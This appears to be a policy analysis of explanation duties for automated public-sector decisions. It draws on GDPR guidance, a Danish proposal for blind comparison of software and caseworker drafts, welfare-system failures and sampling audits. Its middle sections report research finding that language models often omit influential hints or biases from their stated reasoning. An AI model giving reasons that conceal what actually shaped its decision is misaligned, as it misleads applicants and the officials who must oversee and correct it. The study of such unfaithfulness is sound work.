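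According to the authority, no technique sufficiently explains automated decisions made by opaque models, such as large neural networks. Before using such a model, an organisation must therefore work out whether it can meet its duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that organisations using opaque models are unlikely to meet this duty.

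This may be stricter than the Court of Justice requires, because a city can find counterfactuals even for an opaque model by running it again with altered data. That is feasible when the model has only a few inputs. A language model, however, processes whole letters, and nobody can test every way of rewording one. It may also give different answers to the same letter, so if the result changes after a rewording, the rewording may not be the cause.

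The draft rejects the apparently easy solution of asking the language model why it decided as it did. In the authority's example, as described by PPC Land, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then explains that 3 multiplied by itself is 9. The explanation shows that the answer is right, but not how the model produced it.

The consultation closed on 26 May. The authority promised to publish a summary of the responses and use them to revise the text. The final guidance was due later in the year, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, CPDP's announcement of a workshop that the authority organised during the consultation. Until the guidance appears, the passage on opaque models is a regulator's provisional view, and only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

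### Where a language model's reasons come from

Suppose Marta's city uses a language model to decide requests under the hardship clause. The woman who drives in every evening to look after her father applies, and the model produces a refusal: "A home-care service visits your father every evening, so a refusal would not cause you hardship." Her file also contains a note from a clerk, "Third request from this street, probably refuse."

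A language model writes piece by piece, calculating each piece from everything before it, including the file and the instructions. If it writes "refused" before the reasons, the reasons cannot have led to the refusal. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the result, but the clerk's note may have influenced both. The model produces the sentence about home care in the same way, as a likely continuation of the text, and nothing in the process requires that sentence to record which parts of the file determined the result.

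*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested how often models that write out their reasoning before answering leave out something that influenced them. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

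On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. If clerks' notes changed the outcome of 100 hardship requests and the model mentioned the notes at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, 75 applicants would receive letters that gave other reasons for the decision.

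That calculation is only an illustration. The questions came from exams, and the researchers planted the hints. Both models also date from early 2025, so a current model might disclose more. The experiment still shows that detailed, sensible reasons can omit what changed the answer. An authority that wants to rely on a model's stated reasons would have to test that model on the authority's own files.

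This is a serious problem under the GDPR, because the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied". Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* raises a similar objection to all explanations constructed after the event, and concludes that the right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models.

### Checking the reasons against the law and the file

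The usual reply is that a statement of reasons can be tested wherever it came from. An official reviewing the decision to refuse the daughter can check the file to see whether a home-care service visits every evening. If the service stopped coming in March, the reason is false and cannot justify the refusal. If the service does come, the official can consider whether that rules out hardship under the by-law. The official can make both checks without knowing about the clerk's note.

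Under administrative law, courts have long reviewed officials' decisions by examining the stated reasons and the record, usually without trying to reconstruct what the official was thinking. They do this even though an official may refuse a request out of irritation and then write impeccable reasons. Dutch law requires authorities to give sound reasons for their decisions and lets people object and appeal, as the government notes in another letter published by the Eerste Kamer. A Danish proposal builds on this approach and would apply the same duty to give reasons to software and officials.

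The reply works best where the law determines the outcome. If Marta meets all three conditions of the by-law, refusing her is unlawful, however well the letter is written. But under the hardship clause, the same file might support either a permit or a refusal. The home-care service could be a true and relevant reason for refusal, and the daughter might still have received her permit if the clerk had written nothing. Checking the letter against the file would not reveal whether the clerk's words changed the outcome.

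The city could find out whether the clerks' notes affect the model's decisions by running it on past requests with and without them. It would have to run each version several times, because the answers may vary even when the input is the same. If 200 requests produced 30 more refusals with the notes than without them, the city would know that the notes mattered, even if the refusal letters gave other reasons. It could test the effect of surnames or nationalities in the same way. The model is easier to examine in this respect than an official, because nobody can remove a note from an official's memory and have her decide the same case again.

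Someone also has to check the reasons, and applicants often cannot, like the German mother whose letter said that the daycare centres were full. Even reasons that pass every check can show only that the law supports a refusal, not how the software arrived at it, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the applicant to know.

The city could satisfy both laws fairly cheaply for the by-law's three fixed conditions. Coded rules would decide, and the software would record how it reached the result in a rule trace. The language model would only turn that trace into a readable letter. Before sending the letter, the city could use a simple program to check that it contained the same addresses, dates and conditions as the trace.

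## A Danish proposal: the same duty to give reasons for software and officials

Danish municipalities have to give reasons when they refuse someone a benefit, but they do not have to describe what happened in the caseworker's brain. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019) argue in *What's in the Box?* that software should meet the same standard and no higher one. A municipality could then use a model that nobody can interpret, as long as each decision came with proper legal reasons and an official signed it. To check the software, officials would compare some of its drafts with drafts by a colleague, without knowing which was which.

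### Legal reasons and causes

A causal explanation describes what produced a decision, while legal reasons justify it under the law. Suppose a neurologist could record every signal in a caseworker's brain as she refused an application. The applicant could not use the recording to argue that the refusal was unlawful, because the recording would not connect the facts of his case to any legal rule. Olsen and colleagues think the same is true of the weights in a neural network. They support research into more transparent models, but object to making transparency a condition for using software.

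Section 24 of the Danish Act on Public Administration sets out what reasons must contain:

- the specific provisions on which the authority based the decision;
- the main considerations behind any use of discretion;
- the facts that had a considerable influence on the result.

In one case that Olsen and colleagues describe, the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman criticised a municipality for not meeting these requirements. The municipality had stopped payments to a man who was too ill to work, citing only a new health declaration from his doctor. The Ombudsman said it should have explained how the new declaration differed from the old one and why the difference mattered.

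The reasons must also be truthful, which Olsen and colleagues take to mean that they must correctly state the grounds that led to the decision. This makes the line between reasons and causes less sharp than they suggest. If a caseworker refuses an application because she dislikes the applicant, but cites a medical report that would have justified the refusal, her reasons are legally sound but untruthful. The law requires her to state the grounds she acted on, though not the processes in her brain that led to the decision.

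The proposal can deal with this if the official who signs the decision has really considered the draft, because the stated grounds are then her own, wherever the wording came from. If she signs without reading the draft, nobody has acted on those grounds.

### A parent's lost earnings

Olsen and colleagues use the example of a parent who stays at home to look after a sick child. Danish municipalities must compensate parents for lost earnings under certain conditions. The rule used to be in section 42 of the Social Services Act and is now in section 87 of the Children's Act, which Gentofte Kommune's *Pjece om tabt arbejdsfortjeneste efter barnets lov § 87*, a municipal leaflet, quotes. It has four conditions:

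- The parent supports a child under 18 at home.
- The child has a substantial and permanent impairment, or a serious illness that is chronic or long-term.
- The child needs care at home as a necessary consequence.
- It is most appropriate for the mother or father to provide that care.

Compensation can cover anything from a few hours a week to a full-time income, according to a minister's answer published by the Danish parliament.

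Mette Krogh, an invented applicant, has a seven-year-old son, Emil, whose asthma often keeps him home from school. The municipality could refuse her application by writing: "We refuse your application under section 87 of the Children's Act because Emil's asthma is not a serious illness within the meaning of that section. The hospital's letter of 3 May states that he can treat his attacks with an inhaler and has not been admitted in the past year. We have accepted asthma as serious where a child needed supervision at night." Mette could reply that Emil has needed supervision at night since June. She could not have done so if the municipality had written only that his illness did not meet the criteria.

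Software could draft this refusal in two ways. With coded rules, it would look up Emil's illness in a table of serious illnesses and, if that did not settle the matter, check for a letter from a doctor or hospital. This works for a clear diagnosis, but no table can show whether Mette is the best person to care for Emil.

A machine-learning model would find patterns in past decisions, propose the outcome similar applications received, and reuse the wording of those decisions in a draft. Olsen and colleagues compare this to caseworkers looking up earlier cases. They liken the official who finishes the draft to a translator who starts from Google Translate and is judged on the final text.

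### How the comparison works

The proposal has two parts, which a municipality can use separately or together. In the first, the municipality randomly assigns perhaps 80 per cent of applications to the software for drafting and 20 per cent to caseworkers. An official finalises and signs every decision, and the software learns from all of them.

Caseworkers would draft some cases from scratch to keep the software up to date. If the software drafted everything and officials changed little, it would either learn from its own output or stop learning, and practice would stop changing. A caseworker drafting from scratch might recognise that doctors now treat a condition differently. But four-fifths of the new training cases would still have begun as the software's own drafts, so the software might take a long time to learn of such a change.

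The second part is what Olsen and colleagues call an administrative Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine had shown the ability to think if a judge who read its typed answers could not tell them from a person's. The administrative version goes as follows:

1. The municipality selects about one application in ten.
2. A caseworker and the software each draft a decision with reasons, if possible in a standard format so that the style does not reveal the author.
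3. Another official receives both drafts without knowing who or what wrote them.
4. She chooses the draft that decides the case and explains the result more convincingly, finalises it and signs it.
5. The software learns from the final decision.

If a municipality with 1,000 applications a year used both parts of the proposal, the software and a caseworker would each draft a decision on the same 100 applications. Of the other 900, the software would draft decisions on 720 and caseworkers on 180.

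Suppose the caseworker's draft compensates Mette for ten hours a week and the software's draft refuses her. The official picks the draft she finds more convincing, and it becomes the decision. Nobody has to find out why the drafts differed, so the procedure may correct a decision without revealing what was wrong with the software. The municipality could easily keep both drafts and ask someone to investigate the disagreements.

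The proposal also leaves unclear what counts as passing. Olsen and colleagues write at one point that an authority may use the software only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell its decisions from a human's, but in the procedure itself an official chooses the better draft. The second test is more useful. An official might recognise the software's drafts because they always cite the right provision, which would be a poor reason to reject them. If she preferred the software's draft in 50 of the 100 cases, she evidently found it about as good as the caseworkers'. If she preferred it in only 20, the municipality should probably stop using it, but the proposal sets no threshold.

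Hiding the author is a clever precaution against automation bias, since the official cannot defer to the software if she does not know which draft it wrote. Verfassungsblog's *Thoughts on the Black Box* (2022), a later essay by three of the four researchers, calls this "author blindness". It helps much less in the 900 cases with a single draft, where the official has no second draft for comparison and knows that the software wrote four in five.

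Olsen and colleagues respond that approving drafts unread is a problem only if the drafts are legally worse than decisions made entirely by people. Experiments give this argument some support, since people in them often made the software's results worse. But Olsen and colleagues also point out that giving reasons makes officials test the facts against the law. An official who only signs may skip that test. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate, now that generative AI can easily produce justifications.

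The proposal also needs some updating. Olsen and colleagues expected an official's signature to keep the procedure outside the legal limits on full automation, but this has been less certain since the SCHUFA judgment. They also suggested that applicants need not know how the municipality had produced the draft, but the AI Act will require authorities to tell people when a high-risk system helped decide their case. Olsen and colleagues report no trial of the procedure, so the case for its benefits still rests on argument.

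### Coglianese and Lehr's thermometer

Coglianese and Lehr (2019) would require even less explanation of the individual case. *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* distinguishes "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why. Even if an agency published its code and all its data, people might still be unable to explain how a complex model reached a particular result. Coglianese and Lehr argue that US law does not prevent agencies from using such models, because an agency can justify using a model without explaining each result.

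An agency that decides an individual's case would have to disclose what the model predicts and the goal its designers set. The person could check the data held about her. The agency would publish how often the model was wrong on test cases, and show that the software had run correctly and applied the same rules to everyone. Cryptographic methods can prove this last point without revealing the code.

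Coglianese and Lehr compare the model to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, but she does not have to explain how it works.

American courts have accepted arguments of this kind. In a Wisconsin case, a defendant objected that a private firm kept the formula behind his risk score secret. The state's supreme court ruled it was enough that he knew which variables the formula used and could check his own answers. In Texas, however, a federal court let Houston teachers take a claim to trial because they could not verify the secret scores that a school district used to dismiss staff.

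The comparison with a thermometer works only when what the model estimates can be measured independently. When the law sets a temperature, a second thermometer can confirm the reading. An agency can likewise check a prediction about a jobseeker by waiting to see whether they find work. But no instrument measures whether Emil's asthma is "serious" in the legal sense. The municipality could test its model only against officials' decisions, so an accuracy of 94 per cent would mean that the model agreed with officials 94 times in 100.

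That figure would not help Mette find out whether she was among the other six. If her data were correct, she would have nothing left to dispute, and the municipality would not have met section 24. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is more convincing for software that chooses which restaurants to inspect, because the inspector then has to establish any violation herself.

Still, their demand that the software's performance be tested would improve the Danish proposal. Legal reasons give Mette something to contest, but they do not show how often the software is wrong.

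### Reasons that hide an unlawful factor

Olsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to rely on an applicant's gender or income, or even the punctuation in the case notes. If the municipality's model refused fathers more often than mothers, its draft refusal in a borderline case could cite only the child's medical records, and the official who signs it would see nothing wrong. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found similar unstated biases in language models that made hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. For example, some models favoured loan applicants with better English without mentioning it in their reasoning.

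The best reply is that officials hide their motives too, sometimes even from themselves. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. This fairly answers anyone who wants a complete account of every result. But one caseworker's prejudice affects only the cases she handles, while a bias in the model could affect all 820 of its drafts, including the 100 paired ones. Software is also easier to test, because a file can be altered and run again, as with the clerks' notes in Marta's city. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in certain situations, and I think these two differences justify at least demanding more testing.

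The paired drafts could also help here. If the software refused ten fathers whom caseworkers would have compensated, and compensated only one whom they would have refused, the municipality would have reason to investigate. It would see this pattern only if it kept the drafts it did not choose.

### Officials' own mistakes

Counting disagreements does not reveal mistakes that officials and the software share. If caseworkers have wrongly refused parents of children with severe asthma for years, the model will learn to refuse them too. The official who compares the drafts probably learned the same practice, so she may take two matching refusals as confirmation.

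Olsen and colleagues can answer that they promise only to leave applicants no worse off than under human decision-making, and that Mette can still appeal. This is true, but it is a low standard if present decisions are poor. Verfassungsblog concedes that the approach could lock in authorities' current reluctance to give detailed explanations. A better test would include cases that the national appeals board has decided, with its rulings removed. The municipality could then count how often the software and the caseworkers each reached the board's result, although the board can be wrong too.

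### Cases that nobody compares

A one-in-ten sample can easily miss rare situations. If five applications a year involve the same unusual illness, there is about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that the sample includes none of them. The municipality could reduce this risk by always sending unusual cases to both drafters, if it could recognise them in advance.

The proposal is also hard to apply to small, frequent decisions. It requires an official to sign everything, which would take more work than it is worth for most parking permits. Olsen and colleagues leave full automation to later work, and the Verfassungsblog post limits the model to decisions that officials make from written files and a large body of similar earlier cases.

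An authority could still compare the software's draft with an official's in a random sample of cases, without having an official sign every permit. German tax offices similarly examine some returns at random. In a city that issued 50,000 permits a year, a 1 per cent sample would give 500 comparisons, enough to reveal a common fault in the software. But the comparison would miss Marta Lind's problem if the official consulted the same vehicle register. Both drafts would refuse her because of the old address and give the same clear, lawful-looking reason. To catch the error, the official would have to ask Marta for proof of where she lives, or at least show her the address before deciding.

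## What the cases share, and how to design a hybrid system

Five of the systems described so far produced wrong results or gave serious reason to suspect that they had. The table compares how much was at stake, what officials did, who could get an explanation, and how the problem was discovered.

| System | Sensitivity | Human involvement | Who had an explanation | Power to override | How the error came to light |
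|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's electricity discount | Small sums and no judgement, but poor households | None | The ministry; applicants got a bare result | None for the supplier | A non-profit, Civio, reported two errors |
| Australia's Robodebt | High: false debts for people on benefits | Officials stopped asking employers for payroll records | The government knew the method | A tribunal could overturn single debts | Legal advice, tribunal rulings, then a public inquiry |
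| Australia's home-care funding | High: needs judgement, and nobody can give back months without care | An assessor interviews, a delegate signs | The department | None over the level of funding | Complaints and an Ombudsman's investigation |
| Dutch childcare benefit | High: families had to repay large sums | Officials reviewed high-scoring claims | Neither the parents nor the officials who reviewed claims | Officials made the decision | A tip, then a regulator's investigation |
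| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Fairly high: home visits and demands for bank records | Officers checked flagged applications | Staff could see which data led to a flag | Officers could drop a case | The city counted mistaken flags by group |

People lacked explanations mostly because an authority had not provided them, and rarely because the mathematics was complicated. An expert could have followed the calculation in at least four of the five systems.

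The people who could recognise a fault were often not the ones who could correct it. Australian assessors may recognise a wrong result but cannot change it, while Dutch officials could change a result but could not tell whether it was wrong. Amsterdam gave its officers both the reasons for a result and the power to change it, but its pilot still wrongly flagged more women than men. Amsterdam is also the exception in the last column, because it found the problem itself by counting wrong flags before it extended the system.

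All five cases became known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such systems fail. They also do not show that low stakes make a system safe. The Spanish discount involved the smallest sums, yet outsiders needed seven years of litigation to win a right to the code of the system behind it.

### Who pays for a mistake

In every case in the table, the mistake first harmed the person concerned, who went without money or care, had to disprove a debt, or underwent a needless investigation. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares six American welfare systems and treats this as the decisive feature. It rates each system on six characteristics, including the quality of appeals, the point at which people exercise judgement, and who bears the consequences of a false alarm.

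Michigan introduced MiDAS in 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It automatically accused people of fraud and demanded repayment with penalties, and about 40,000 of the accusations were false. Los Angeles County, by contrast, uses a model to predict who may become homeless so it can offer them help. If the model wrongly flags someone, the county spends money on a person who might have managed without help. Preliminary results suggest that the programme reduces homelessness, but the main experimental evidence is still unpublished.

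The comparison fits the five cases, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Dedyaev coded everything alone and chose the systems to illustrate different parts of his theory. Los Angeles and Michigan also had different aims. An authority that collects debts cannot avoid harming people by mistake just by deciding to bear the cost itself, but it can wait to collect the money until any review is over. Explanation was not among the six characteristics, so the study cannot show whether it would have helped.

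The Allegheny County case suggests that good oversight by staff may not be enough. Child-welfare workers there use the risk score as one input to their own judgement, and the county publishes how often they override it. Dedyaev thinks this has kept the system from becoming more punitive. But after nine years of outside evaluations and criticism, families still had no way to appeal against a score.

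### What a random check can find

Suppose Marta Lind's city decides on 50,000 parking permits a year and officials check a random sample. An error affects a share *p* of decisions, the officials check *n* of them, and they recognise a share *d* of the errors they see. Each check then finds the error with probability *pd*. The chance of finding at least one example is

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.2 per cent, 100 decisions a year are wrong, and a sample of 1,500 decisions will contain about three of them. If the officials checking the sample recognise one error in five (*d* = 0.2), they have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise four in five (*d* = 0.8), the chance is 91 per cent. These values are invented, but they show that officials can check a wrong decision without noticing the error.

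An explanation may raise *d*, for instance by showing Marta's two addresses side by side to the official. An official who decides the case afresh can also raise *d* without any explanation of the software, if they use new evidence. Without such an explanation or new evidence, *d* is close to zero for an error like Marta's, and a larger sample will hardly help.

American states already make thorough checks of this kind in SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how each state draws a random sample of recipients every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information about their circumstances. The sample contains only people who receive benefits, so it cannot reveal wrongful refusals. Marta's city would have to sample refused applications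 separately.

The formula gives a rough idea of when thorough checks are worth the extra time. For rare errors, the result depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *d*. With *d* at 0.2, the city would need about 6,000 checks to reach a 91 per cent chance. With *d* at 0.8, it would need a quarter as many, so thorough checks save time overall if each takes less than four times as long as a quick one. The city can estimate *d* by planting known errors in the sample. This is safer than assuming that an explanation helps, since explanations made some decisions worse among the European employment counsellors.

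### Which cases to automate, and who may refuse

Finland's test for automation is whether a case needs judgement, and Canada's is how much harm a system could do. An authority could apply both and add a third test, whether the facts are reliable. When software stopped a housing benefit because an employer had reported March pay twice, that decision would have passed the Finnish test but failed the other two. The main drawback of using all three tests is that fewer decisions could be automated. The argument for combining them is based on how these systems failed, since no experiment described here compared the tests. Public acceptance is a poor substitute for the tests, because British respondents' views on human involvement barely differed between visas and parking permits.

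Marta's city could let software grant permits in cases that pass and have an official decide every refusal. Finnish Customs does something similar with requests for review, and Canada's visa model can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse her. If 10 per cent of the city's applications needed an official and each took ten minutes, they would take about 830 hours a year, roughly half of one person's working time. The city would also lose some money on permits it should not have granted. This seems worthwhile, but the evidence is indirect. The Los Angeles programme shows that software can work without a power to refuse, but nobody there had to choose between applicants' claims and a strict legal rule.

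Under this arrangement, officials see only the applications that the software did not grant, so they may come to treat the referral itself as a bad sign. To prevent this, the city could mix in some applications that the software would have granted, without marking them. Those applicants would wait a little longer.

### Sending the right cases to people

A hybrid system can send officials the outputs about which a language model is least certain, but Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, found that how well this works can depend heavily on small technical choices. She had GPT-4o, an older language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. She tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 68 to 70 per cent.

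The program calculated a score from the probability the model assigned to a topic code at a chosen point in its output. A hypothetical rule that sent every output scoring below 0.99 to a person would have selected between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on the configuration. In the default configuration, it would have selected 36 per cent, and 84 per cent of the remaining outputs were correct, compared with 70 per cent of all outputs. When the model reasoned first, the rule would have selected only 0.9 per cent, and the accuracy of the rest was practically unchanged.

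Part of this difference may be an artefact, because if the model reasons first, the program may read the score before the model has reached its final answer. But an authority could make the same mistake and still claim truthfully that officials review all uncertain cases. Sorting questions is also much simpler than deciding on a benefit, and the experiment did not test what reviewers would do.

Sending officials the cases on which several configurations disagree would not solve the problem. All eight configurations chose the same topic for 908 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different one for 191 of these. The coders may sometimes have been wrong, but agreement between configurations of one model is weak evidence that they were. The city should therefore retest its selection rule whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and keep checking a random sample of unselected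 cases.

What the official receives also matters. Chohlas-Wood simulated reviews of SNAP cases before payment, comparing risk scores with AI flags. Risk scores rank whole cases by how likely they are to contain an error, while flags point to particular discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In the combined method, reviewers checked the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the cases without flags.

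From October 2027, states whose payment error rate is 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. In the simulation, the combined method brought 26 of the 27 places at or above this limit below it. Risk scores alone did so for 25 and flags alone for 19. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined method.

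Much of that advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer would need five minutes to check a flag and would correct a real error 80 per cent of the time, whereas an ordinary search of one part of a case would take ten minutes and succeed half the time. He also assumed that AI would find 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, although no AI system read one. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places when he varied these numbers, but a state would still need a trial with real files.

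Flags are a sound idea because they direct an official to a fact she can check. A flag on Marta's two addresses would be more useful than a risk score of 60. But flags miss errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. They can also serve the authority's interests better than the applicant's. The simulation measured wrong payments to eligible households, so a state could improve on that measure without helping anyone it had wrongly refused.

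Officials may not use a risk score as its designers expect, either. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. An authority that refers its mid-range cases to people should therefore expect the score to add little to their judgement.

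### Reasons for the person, the official and the auditor

An auditor, Marta and the official who reviews her case need different information, so one document is unlikely to serve all of them. Preparing separate documents takes time, but when the rules are written as code, the software can fill in much of what Marta and the official need.

Public algorithm registers show what happens when the intended reader is unclear. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a Dutch city's register entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare rules and advises caseworkers. They worked with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society organisations. The entry gave only "Yes" for whether the city had assessed the program's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, and included no findings.

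The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and found that the city did not track error rates. According to the assessment, errors did happen but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An outsider who read only the register would have seen just a "Yes", which is more reassuring than the assessment itself. One ombudsman employee thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

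The study is small, and the harms it describes are possible scenarios that the researchers worked out from participants' comments. In one, a caseworker follows Avola's advice when a register check has failed because a person's data are out of date, much as in Marta's case. The city could make the register more useful by publishing the full assessments and regular error counts, which an ombudsman or a journalist might read even though Marta probably never would.

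People who contest a decision often have help, and their helpers have information needs of their own. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design an interface for challenging the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The counsellors prioritised procedural information and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short explanations that took account of how the information might affect their clients emotionally.

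With such a tool, Nadia Visser's counsellor in Amsterdam could change Visser's number of addresses from three to one, see the flag disappear, and ask whether the city's address records were right. In an earlier experiment, interactive explanations did not make a child-welfare decision seem fairer to the public, but a counsellor would use them to look for grounds to object. The counsellors' preferences do not prove that the tool would help them win more appeals, and the study found that human intervention remained crucial. An authority that cannot afford an interactive tool could start by telling counsellors whom to call.

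### Time to override and a fresh decision on appeal

An official who approves three hundred prepared refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which is unlikely to allow a serious review, whatever explanation the system provides. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue that officials need time and support to analyse and overturn results, and that whoever oversees a system must be able to suspend it or end its use. They write for organisations that campaign on digital rights and public benefits, and they acknowledge that research has not yet established which forms of oversight work best for benefits. Every minute of review also reduces the saving that led the authority to automate.

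Experience with the software may also make officials worse at checking it. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. To counter this, the city could have officials write down their own decision in some cases before seeing the software's. It should also review a sample of their overrides, because people overrode many correct results in most of the experiments.

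Appeals can fail for the same reasons. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban observe that American hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different result because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. The appeal then only checks that the software ran. The reviewer should apply the legal criteria to the evidence herself, and benefits should continue until she decides, although the state will be unable to recover some of the money paid to people who lose.

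Even with a good appeal procedure, some people never appeal, but a city can learn more from the appeals it receives by recording the cause of each error. In the Dutch city with the register, each complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, and de Troya and colleagues suspect that nobody analyses complaints together. If so, ten caseworkers could each correct one outdated address without anyone realising that the register is slow to update.

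### Reopening cases and switching the system off

Once the city knows why it refused Marta, it should find everyone else it refused for the same reason. If it has kept a full record of each decision, it can search for refusals in which the two addresses differed and ask those applicants for proof of where they live. If 10 of the 100 people affected had complained, the search would help the 90 who had not.

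Keeping such records means storing sensitive data for years, well beyond the AI Act's six-month minimum, so the city must limit who can see the records. With coded rules or a fixed statistical model, the city can correct the data and run the old version again. A language model is less dependable. In Yorke's experiment, 5 per cent of the questions changed topic at least once in five identical runs. An official would therefore have to decide the reopened cases.

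Someone must also be able to stop a system that keeps making mistakes. According to Dedyaev, MiDAS was started by one administrative decision, but reversing its effects took nine years, a ruling by Michigan's supreme court and a $20 million settlement. New York's labour department claimed that its detection system had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked. The auditors had no power to enforce their findings, and the system stayed in use. Amsterdam ended its pilot within weeks of an adviser's recommendation. It still had caseworkers who could take over, and keeping such staff is the main cost of being able to stop a system.

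Marta's city could decide in advance to stop automatic refusals if the yearly sample reveals two errors with the same cause, and to resume them once someone has corrected that cause. Automatic grants could continue in the meantime. Under the numbers assumed earlier, a fault that affects 100 people a year would have a 69 per cent chance of triggering this rule if officials recognise four errors in five, but only a 12 per cent chance if they recognise one in five. The rule would occasionally stop automatic refusals over two harmless slips, which would give officials some extra work, but without a stop, a serious fault would keep depriving people of permits.
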